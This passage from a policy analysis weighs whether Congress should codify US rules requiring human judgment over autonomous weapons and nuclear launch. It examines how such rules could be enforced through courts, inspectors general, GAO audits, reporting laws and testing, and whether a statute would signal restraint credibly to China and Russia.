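One success in three attempts is far too small a sample to estimate how often a law on autonomous weapons would prevent a reversal, so it cannot replace the invented figures in the insurance test. The cases suggest that the details of a statute matter a great deal, because only the interrogation limit had no expiry date, had no usable waiver, and kept its majority in Congress.

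### Why the cases cannot prove that statutes work

Congress is more likely to codify a rule that already has broad support, and such a rule would probably last longer even without a statute. The 78 Senate votes for the interrogation amendment are evidence that the law is strong, but also that the rule might have survived without it.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 military rules, 50 popular and 50 contested. A popular rule has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years and a contested rule has a 40 percent chance, whether or not Congress codifies it. Congress codifies 40 of the popular rules and 10 of the contested ones.

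| | Popular rules | Contested rules | Rules that last ten years | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codified | 40 | 10 | 36 + 4 = 40 | 80% |
| Left as policy | 10 | 40 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 50% |

The survival rate is 30 percentage points higher for codified rules here, even though codification has no effect on survival. A researcher who could not measure popularity would attribute the whole difference to the law.

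The opposite bias is also possible. Congress sometimes codifies a rule because its members expect someone to attack it. The Federalist Society's *The Re-emerging Bipartisan Consensus Against Torture* recalls that when the Senate passed the interrogation limit in November 2015, several presidential candidates had recently been asked whether they would bring back "enhanced interrogation". If Congress mostly protects rules that are in danger, statutes will look less effective than they are. Both biases partly apply to the proposals on autonomous weapons, since nearly everyone endorses human responsibility in principle but the president has ordered a rewrite of the policy.

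Landmines are a slightly better comparison, because the same governments had a policy on using them and a law on exporting them. From 1992 to 2014 the export ban held while the policy on use changed several times. After the law apparently lapsed, only policy restricted exports, and a president made an exception within about ten years.

But the United States also gave up little under the export moratorium. Congress found in 1992 that the State Department had approved only ten commercial export licenses for antipersonnel mines in the previous decade, worth $980,000 in total. While the moratorium was in force, no partner in a war as large as Ukraine's was asking for the mines. A rule on autonomous weapons would be more like the policy on using mines, since the Pentagon is spending heavily on autonomous weapons and expects to need them itself.

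Political scientists have studied much larger samples. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that they were in more danger when the partisan makeup of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) examined executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that political conditions also affect how long an order lasts. Neither study compares the same rule as a statute and as an order, so neither shows how many years codification adds. Domestic programs also have beneficiaries who lobby to keep them, while a limit on weapons usually has few.

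This research fits the history of the low-yield ban, which a Democratic Congress passed and a Republican one repealed. It also suggests that the size and makeup of the majority behind a rule on autonomous weapons could matter as much as the rule's legal form. Neither chamber has voted separately on the autonomous weapons provisions. Such a vote would be a better guide to how long they are likely to last than the narrow House vote on the whole defense bill.

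## Who could enforce a codified rule

Even a precisely worded statute can be symbolic if officials can ignore it without consequences, though critics who call the 2026 bills symbolic mostly complain about vague wording.

A program office is more likely to violate the rule by deciding that it does not cover a weapon than by openly defying it, and that kind of violation is harder to detect. Suppose Congress enacts the Senate committee's text while the Army is buying a loitering munition that searches for missile launchers. A war has started and commanders want the drone quickly. The program office decides that the drone is not an autonomous weapon because a commander picks the type of launcher before takeoff. No official verifies the design, and the Army ships 500 drones to a unit overseas. The office does not ask for an exception because it believes it does not need one.

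At first, only program staff, the manufacturer's engineers, a few lawyers and perhaps some testers know about a violation. Most of them could be prosecuted for giving classified details to a reporter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's working group on autonomous weapons includes the general counsel and the director of operational test and evaluation. Either might notice a weapon that never came before the group. The soldiers who launch the drone know how it behaves but not who approved it.

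### Objections from inside the military

A soldier who learned about the missing review could refuse to launch the drone, but would probably lose the resulting court-martial. Troops must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously criminal. The standard example of an obviously criminal order is Lieutenant William Calley's order to kill unarmed villagers at My Lai in 1968. An order to attack enemy missile launchers is not obviously criminal, because the target is legitimate and the defect is that officials in Washington did not sign off on the weapon.

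Michael New, an Army medic, tried a similar argument in 1995. He refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia, partly because Congress had not given the mission the approval he believed a statute required. The military judge treated the deployment's legality as a political question outside the court's authority, and the highest military court upheld his conviction in 2001.

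Even discussing refusal has become risky. In November 2025 Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly joined four House members in a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth censured Kelly, a retired Navy captain, in January 2026, and a federal judge temporarily blocked further punishment the next month.

Military lawyers would be better placed to object because they review new weapons before the Army fields them. Federal law also forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers. But they can only advise, and the defense secretary can replace them. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said lawyers should not be roadblocks.

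A statute would still strengthen a lawyer's objection. If the review is only department policy, the deputy secretary can answer the objection by waiving or rewriting the policy. If the law requires the review, the lawyer can write that the shipment is illegal, and a more senior official has to approve the shipment despite that opinion. Many officials would hesitate, especially if they expected a later administration to read the file.

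Anyone in the chain could also go to the department's inspector general, who can investigate and publish findings but cannot order the Army to recall a drone. The secretary may block an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans, though the law requires that Congress be told. In December 2025 the inspector general's office found that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal, but he stayed in the job.

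The law restricting the removal of inspectors general has also been hard to enforce. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### Courts

Outsiders who wanted to sue over the drones would first need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court denied standing to conservationists who objected to American support for projects abroad but had no firm plans to visit the affected animals. An arms control group would face a similar problem. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the court required a feared injury to be "certainly impending", which would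 exclude nearly anyone who feared being hit by a drone in the future.

Individual members of Congress would also have difficulty suing to enforce the rule. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that six lawmakers could not sue over a general loss of legislative power. An appeals court relied on that case in 2000 to dismiss a suit by House members who argued that President Clinton's air war over Kosovo broke the War Powers Resolution. A whole chamber that voted to sue would have a stronger claim, particularly in a dispute over spending, but the law is unsettled.

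One soldier's suit failed, though soldiers might seem to have a better case because they have to carry out the orders. Nathan Smith, an Army captain posted to Kuwait, sued in 2016, arguing that Congress had not authorized the war against the Islamic State. The trial judge dismissed the suit because Smith lacked standing and the case raised a political question. Smith then left the Army, and in 2018 an appeals court found the case moot.

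Someone injured by the drone would have standing but would face other barriers. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members cannot sue the government for injuries arising from their service, so the family of an American soldier killed by an untested drone would probably lose. Foreign victims have also lost. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), an appeals court refused to review a drone strike that had killed two men in Yemen. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but asked who would check the president if judges did not, and called congressional oversight a joke.

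The court in *Jaber* relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave a matter to Congress and the president if the Constitution assigns it to those branches or if there is no legal standard to apply. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), after National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University. Students wanted a court to supervise the Guard's training, but the justices said that training, equipping and controlling a military force are professional military judgments.

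Codification would help overcome the political question doctrine. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a dispute over a passport law was not a political question merely because it touched foreign policy, since judges only had to interpret the statute and decide whether it was constitutional. Judges could likewise tell from a file whether an official verified a weapon before fielding it. Deciding whether a commander exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment is much closer to what the Court declined to do in *Gilligan*. The procedural duties would therefore be easier to enforce than the main standard if a case ever got past standing.

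A rival manufacturer may be the most promising plaintiff. A company that loses a contract can protest that the government broke a procurement law, and its lost business counts as an injury. If the company paid for the required tests and lost to a competitor that skipped them, it could argue that the Army had not followed its own rules. But the Army might answer that the review governs weapons policy, not the purchase, and the company might not want to sue its largest customer.

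If a judge reached the merits, the government could object that Congress may not manage how the forces fight, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. President George W. Bush used this argument when he signed the Detainee Treatment Act in 2005, saying the administration would interpret its limits consistently with the president's powers as commander in chief. However, the Constitution also lets Congress make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces", and Congress decides which weapons to pay for. In the 1952 case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. The objection therefore seems weak against a duty to test a drone before buying it and stronger against a rule that dictates a commander's choices during a battle.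 A ban on automated nuclear launch falls between the two, but it is easier to defend because it would leave the decision with the president.

### Spending limits

A funding ban would fall under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. If Congress bars the use of funds for an unreviewed weapon, no money is available for that weapon, and any spending on it violates the act. The department must report violations to the president and Congress. Officials can lose their jobs, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, though no official is known to have gone to prison for one.

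The Obama administration's exchange of five Guantanamo detainees for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl in 2014 shows how limits on Pentagon spending are enforced in practice. Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money on such transfers without notifying congressional committees 30 days in advance, and the Pentagon did not do so. After the detainees had left, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the department had broken both the notice rule and the Antideficiency Act by spending about $988,000. The department disagreed, and nobody was prosecuted.

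A funding ban would matter most before the drones are shipped. Budget staff and contracting officers are personally answerable for the money they release, and they tend to ask for proof that a condition has been met. A law that only requires a review does not normally involve them. Congress could involve them by adding one sentence that bars funds for any covered weapon that no official has verified.

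GAO can also look for violations before anyone complains. In October 2026 it published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects, including some for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines differ from Directive 3000.09, but the finding makes it harder to accept a general assurance that the military complies with its policies.

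Like an inspector general, GAO can only make recommendations, which take time to carry out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) recommended department-wide guidance for buying AI, and part of the Pentagon's response was still in internal review in May 2025. The department acted faster on a 2022 recommendation about its AI strategy, which it met in November 2023.

### What committees can do

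The armed services committees have more leverage than any of these bodies because the Pentagon needs their cooperation every year. In the fiscal year 2026 defense act, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the department handed over several overdue reports and unedited videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. A committee that learned about the drones could propose withholding part of the program's budget in the same way.

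The Senate also confirms the deputy secretary, the under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so senators can ask nominees at their hearings whether they will enforce the review. Blocking nominees is less reliable. Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for much of 2023 over the Pentagon's abortion travel policy, but the department kept the policy.

Committees cannot cancel an executive decision they dislike. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down one-chamber vetoes of executive actions, so Congress has to pass a new law to overturn one. It usually relies on lesser pressure instead. Basumallik and colleagues describe a March 2026 letter in which Senator Jim Banks gave the Pentagon 60 days to brief staff on its plans for the AI steering committee that Congress had created. They think sustained interest from even one or a few members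 can keep a task high on the department's list. Members can apply this pressure only if they know about the drones.

### The three reporting laws

Congress has passed three laws since 2023 to find out how the department uses the directive. None would clearly have revealed the drones.

| Law | What the Pentagon must tell the committees | When | Would it reveal the drones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with reasons | Within 30 days | No, because the text did not change |
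| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons that officials approved, rejected, exempted by waiver or are still reviewing | By December 31 each year, 2025 to 2029 | Probably not, because the drones fit none of these groups |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the rationale, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days | No, because nobody requested a waiver |

The annual report is the most useful of the three. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments of autonomous weapons* explains that the department must list the dates of approvals and waivers and keep the main report unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. A year later, Congress also required information on legal reviews. Because the law calls for a "comprehensive report" on deployment as well as approval, a careful official might include a weapon that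 had skipped the approval process. But an official who believed that the drones were semi-autonomous would leave them out in good faith.

Section 1061 is more durable. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* puts the waiver notice requirement in Title 10 without an end date and covers "any successor directive", so the department cannot escape it by issuing a new edition. But if the new edition dropped the senior review altogether, there would be nothing to waive and the notices would stop. The committees would learn of that change under the 2024 law.

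It is hard to say what the three laws have produced. The first annual report was due on December 31, 2025, and the second is due at the end of this month. The public record does not show whether the department delivered the first one on time, and no waiver notice has become public. The department may still have met the deadline, because a committee can keep an unclassified report in its files without publishing it. The rewrite of the directive that President Trump ordered may also have been completed without becoming public. If Hegseth signed a new text on the September 3 deadline, the committees should have heard by early October.

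The Pentagon has a generally poor record with such deadlines. The number of reports Congress requires from it rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020, according to GAO figures in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*. Staff go through each defense act almost line by line to find new reporting requirements, and identifying and assigning them can take three to six months. According to the same article, Emil Michael said in June 2026 that AI could draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. A list of approved weapons and dates should require neither AI nor that much staff time.

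Reporting duties also give outsiders a claim that courts will hear. Anyone can request a government document under the Freedom of Information Act and, if an agency refuses, sue without showing any other injury. The department could withhold classified parts, but it would have to justify doing so. A journalist might therefore get a judge to order the release of the annual report, even if no judge would hear a case about the drones themselves.

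### Testing and incident records

The Senate draft would add ways to discover a violation without relying on the program office to report it. One is testing under the director of operational test and evaluation, whose independent office Congress created in 1983. A major program must already normally wait for the director to report on its tests to the secretary and Congress before it enters full production, so a missing report delays the program without a lawsuit.

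The office may not have enough staff to do the new work. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff reduced to 46, about half the earlier number. With so few people, it would probably depend on data from the manufacturer and the Army, which both want the drone to pass. Congress can restore the money, and Senator Chris Coons, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that drafts the Senate's defense spending bill. If lawmakers enact the testing duty but accept the cut, they will have difficulty rebutting the charge of symbolism.

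GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. It found that wider use of the companies' methods could improve weapons testing while also speeding up acquisitions, and it made 13 recommendations.

The incident repository would be most useful after something went wrong. Suppose one of the drones dives at a fuel truck and narrowly misses. The unit files a report, and an analyst looks for the weapon's verification and finds none. Targeting records would then show whether the software mistook the truck for a launcher or an operator drew the search area badly. A near miss could expose the missing review before anyone died, provided that the drone had transmitted its records and the unit was willing to report.

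Military units may be unwilling to report problems to a Pentagon database. In civil aviation, pilots send safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and get some protection from penalties in return. The Senate draft protects operators who raise concerns, but the database would not be independent of the offices that buy and use the weapons unless Congress placed it outside them.

The House bill has its own reporting system for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, Bryan Clark calls it one of the most "disruptive" House amendments. He sees it as an attempt to make Pentagon leaders legally responsible for telling Congress when a model operates outside legal bounds, on a subject where the department has made clear it does not want much oversight.

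### Why detection matters more than the standard

In the insurance test for codification, e stood for the share of wrongful reversals that a statute would prevent. It depends heavily on whether anyone finds out:

e = s + (1 − s) × n × b

Here s is the share of cases in which officials obey simply because the rule is law, n is the chance that someone with leverage learns of a violation, and b is the chance that the department then backs down.

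Suppose s is 20 percent and b is 50 percent. If n is 25 percent, e is 30 percent, which under the earlier invented figures is the break-even point for a law that keeps current weapons policy and allows few waivers. If n rises to 75 percent, e is 50 percent and the law is clearly worth having. Reporting also adds some routine burden, and b would fall if committee leaders did not want to confront a president of their own party.

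A law that only restated "appropriate levels of human judgment" would do little to raise n. Its main effect would be on s, because it would give lawyers and cautious officials a firmer reason to say no. The testing, records and reports would probably add more, since they create evidence that people outside the program can check. They would also fit within the general framework that Paul Scharre, a drafter of the 2012 directive, recommended in June 2026, which would leave the Pentagon free to move quickly. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the department's AI center, agreed that policy alone was not enough, though after 36 years in uniform he understood the wish to be left alone.

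The drones expose a gap that Congress could easily close. Officials already have to document exemptions from the senior review, but only internally. Congress could require the annual report to list every weapon that can search for its own targets, including those the department considers semi-autonomous, and to explain why any of them did not go through the review. The program office would then have to defend its reading of the law to the committees within a year.

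## Whether rivals would take a statute as a signal

Some supporters of codification hope that a statute would reassure foreign governments, which could read it even though they could not sue over an American weapon or attend a committee briefing. In an essay on AI and nuclear command, Guerra (2025) recommends writing a human-in-the-loop rule into federal law and pursuing international cooperation.

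If Chinese or Russian leaders thought that American software might launch missiles without a person's approval, they would have a reason to keep their forces on higher alert or to automate their response. A believable American promise to require that approval would weaken this reason. But a government that planned to automate its launches would make the same promise, so rivals need some way to tell whether it is sincere.

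### Why a costly promise is easier to believe

Political scientists call a statement that places no burden on the speaker "cheap talk". A costly signal is an act that shows intent because its burden would deter anyone without that intent. Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands.

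Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to send such a signal. Leaders tie their hands when they create "audience costs", penalties that their own public will impose later if they do not follow through. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to work in every real case.

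A statute mostly ties a government's hands. Passing it requires little sacrifice, but a government that later wants to abandon the policy has to win a vote for repeal or break the law. A president who had only announced the policy in a speech would just have to explain the change.

Fearon's examples are mainly about proving that a country will fight, whereas a law on human control promises restraint. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the theory to a different promise of restraint, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They find sunk costs nearly useless for this purpose, because a government with aggressive plans gains even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals and so would be willing to incur the same costs up front.

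This is a problem for some of the signals that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested for AI in 2023. For example, CSET counts large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. The facilities might well make American weapons safer, but a government that wanted reliable weapons with no human control would also build such facilities.

### What a statute would cost a government that wanted automation

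Suppose a US government secretly wanted to automate nuclear launch. Its signature on a ban would mislead rivals, so the ban works as a signal only if such a government would refuse to sign. A simple condition describes this:

H < V < S

H is what the law costs a government that means to keep humans in control, V is what a government gains if rivals believe it, and S is what the law costs a government that secretly wants automation. The secretive government could obey the law and lose the system, or build the system anyway and risk exposure. It would choose the cheaper course:

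S = the smaller of G and d × P

G is the value it places on the system, d is the chance of exposure, and P is the damage from exposure, including prosecutions, lost funding and the reaction abroad.

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 5, V is 30, G is 100 and P is 200. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, S is 20, so the secretive government signs and rivals learn nothing from its signature. If the chance is 40 percent, S is 80 and the government refuses. Being caught breaking a promise made only in a speech might do damage of 20, so even with a 40 percent chance of exposure, the expected damage would be just 8.

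Patell and Guest's point about aggressive governments makes the test harder to pass. If the secretive government valued reassurance at 90 because it had more to hide, it would sign even at 40 percent.

The condition is even harder to meet for conventional weapons. H is higher because an honest military would lose more from a strict rule, and S is lower because a dishonest one could label a weapon semi-autonomous or ask for a waiver. Rivals would therefore learn less about American intentions from a law on autonomous weapons than from a ban on automated launch.

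In the model, the government is also a single actor making one choice. In practice, the president would probably sign these provisions as part of the NDAA, a bill of more than a trillion dollars. A president might sign it for the funding despite disliking the rules on autonomy, as the White House's objection to the House text suggests. Rivals would learn more about the president from a signature on a free-standing bill, and more about Congress from a separate vote.

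A law can still constrain a later president who never wanted it. This matters because a signal may accurately reveal one administration's intentions but little about the next one's, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. A statute reduces this problem more than a speech does because it stays in force until Congress repeals it. Congress has repealed such limits before, but it has to do so in public, so rivals would get some warning.

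Directive 3000.09 offers no such warning, and foreign governments cannot tell from public documents whether the Pentagon has finished its rewrite.

### What rivals could check

A missile looks the same from a satellite whether a crew or a program can fire it. Patell and Guest, writing about AI in general, say a rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about lack the dangerous capability or tendency, and that no others exist. Both are very difficult to verify, and engineers can change software after an inspection.

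A rival can watch the people and money around a weapon more easily than its software. American budgets, audits, hearings and leaks reveal a good deal, and anyone running a program that broke the law would have to conceal it from all of them. The reporting and testing duties in the 2026 bills could help foreign governments as well as Congress, but only where the results are public. CSET warns that openness as a signal can conflict with the need for security. Congress could also promise something more visible than a software ban, such as keeping launch crews at their posts, since crews need training, housing and a budget.

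Rivals would also look for exceptions, such as the clause in the Senate committee's nuclear ban that defers to other statutes. A Chinese lawyer who knew how President Biden got around the export limit on cluster munitions could reasonably conclude that the text of a ban would not determine what the United States did.

Patell and Guest argue that rivals don't need complete confidence. When an adversary is unsure about American plans, they argue, a modest increase in reassurance may be enough to prevent a drastic reaction, and several weak measures together may achieve what none could alone. This seems right for a statute, which could support inspections, talks and public testing without replacing them.

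It is less clear that voters would punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. A statute has some advantage because it is also a promise to Americans, so a president who secretly automated nuclear launch would have deceived Congress as well as China.

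Rivals may also misunderstand the policy that Congress wants to codify. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American human-in-the-loop requirement for autonomous weapons that does not exist. If foreign leaders believe the rule is stricter than it is, a law that spelled out "appropriate levels of human judgment" might reassure them less than their mistake does, even though it would be more binding than the current policy. This is not a reason to keep them misinformed, since they may discover the truth in a crisis.

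### Experiments on automated threats

The closest experimental evidence concerns automated threats, not promises to avoid automation. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invading force. Putin kept control of the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

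The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Among those who read about the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

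The researchers repeated the study in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, this time leaving out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, asked 117 members of the British Parliament to consider both versions of the threat. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in each case, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

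None of this shows that a ban would reassure anyone, because the participants were British, the threat was Russian, and none of them read about a law. The results do suggest that automation can give a government some leverage in a crisis. A government that renounced it would therefore give something up, which is part of what a costly signal requires.

The leverage also depends on publicity. A government that wants an automated system to frighten its rivals has to tell them about it, and under a statutory ban it would be announcing that it had broken the law. A ban would therefore be a fairly good safeguard against such a government. It would be a much weaker safeguard against one that wants the system as insurance in case an attack kills its leaders, because that government has less need to disclose it. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system largely secret, and the American analyst Bruce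 Blair described it publicly only in 1993.

### Whether restraint would look like weakness

Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, who criticized the 2023 nuclear bill, expected Russia and China to have less reason to negotiate once Congress had ruled out automated launch. They have also argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a "dead hand" of its own, which gives rivals a reason to doubt a ban. A Russian planner might see a ban as proof that this view had lost, or as a concession that a later Congress could withdraw.

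Patell and Guest respond to a similar complaint, that reassuring adversaries concedes too much. They point out that the United States would benefit from a lower risk of war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win.

How much the United States would concede depends on the weapon. American submarines at sea could retaliate after a surprise attack without an automated system, as long as someone survived to give the order and could get it through. Anyone who trusts those arrangements will think that banning such a system concedes very little, but McGiffin and Lowther do not trust them, so they think a ban would invite a first strike.

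A detailed law on conventional weapons could give an enemy something to exploit, such as a rule that every loitering munition must break off its attack when it loses contact. The Pentagon could keep the exact behavior secret, but then rivals could not use it to judge American restraint.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, draws a similar conclusion about diplomacy in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*. It considers an agreement on nuclear weapons far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons, because automation can bring a decisive advantage on the battlefield.

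### What the United States obtained without a statute

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. It recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. It suggested including the affirmation in the next nuclear posture review, without requiring a statute. The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify such commitments, but thought the commitments could still reduce each country's incentive to build risky systems.

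The Biden administration largely followed this advice. Britain and France joined the 2022 working paper on human control, and Britain separately promised that year to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. These statements help establish a common standard, but neither ally feared an American attack, so their support is little evidence of whether the promise would persuade a rival.

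In February 2023 the State Department launched its non-binding Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which included a provision that governments should keep human control over nuclear decisions. The version that other governments began endorsing that November left out this provision. It kept commitments on testing, training, senior oversight and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, many of which resemble requirements in Directive 3000.09. More than 50 governments endorsed it, but Russia and China did not.

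China accepted a narrower commitment a year later. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had held since October 2019. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits that dialogue with laying the groundwork for the statement.

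In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, reads the Lima statement broadly, as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. But the statement covers only the launch decision. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes that decision from the wider use of AI in nuclear command networks.

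China may want to protect that wider use. In a policy brief on Chinese views, Yuan (2026) describes interest in generative AI as a source of information for commanders and a debate about the benefits and risks of AI in nuclear forces. A promise that covers only the final decision would not restrict such tools.

| Commitment | Governments | Form | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Paper for a treaty conference | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
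| Political Declaration, November 2023 | United States and more than 50 others, but not Russia or China | Non-binding declaration | No nuclear rule; general oversight of military AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | United States, China | Written statement after a leaders' meeting | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States, China | Oral account by a US official | Major military operations |

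### The Trump-Xi talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one description of the agreement, Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, he said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

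For most weapons, the second version would require less than Directive 3000.09 already does. A single drone strike is probably not a major operation, and a person can be "involved" in an operation without approving any particular attack. But the agreement would at least extend beyond nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima statement.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. This makes the agreement a weak signal, since each side could later deny having promised anything specific.

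An earlier summit in September may prove more useful. The two governments agreed there to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong ship, a quick explanation might matter more than either country's domestic law.

### Russia and Perimeter

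The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has not.

Perimeter makes the gap more worrying, although McGiffin and Lowther overstate how automatic it was. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. At least in that version, a person therefore still had to act. Some form of the system may remain active.

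Russia could arguably keep this arrangement and still promise a human in the loop. Its reluctance may come more from wanting to preserve ambiguity, or from its wider dispute with NATO, than from doubts about American software. If so, an American statute would not overcome that reluctance.

### What a law might still add

Washington got public commitments from Britain, France and China without a statute. Congress did not enact section 1638, its declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, until December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting. It was in force before the Shenzhen talks, but Bessent did not mention it or any other American law in the remarks that AsiaOne carried. Horowitz observed that foreign leaders do cite American policy on autonomous weapons, though often inaccurately.

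These commitments are only statements so far. It is unclear whether Beijing changed any weapon or procedure because of the Lima statement, or whether it believes the American half of the promise. A statute might make that half slightly more credible, mainly because a new president would find it harder to withdraw. Between March and May 2026, for example, Chinese officials had reason to wonder whether the Trump administration still stood by the 2022 pledge, and a law would have given them less reason to doubt it.

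*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggests that nuclear-armed states should identify the specific features of AI systems that they find destabilizing. Their answers could show Congress which promises would most reassure rivals. The Senate committee's draft covers the decision to launch, which China has already agreed to keep under human control. A ban that also covered executing the launch would go further than China's commitment and give American negotiators a specific text to ask Beijing to match.
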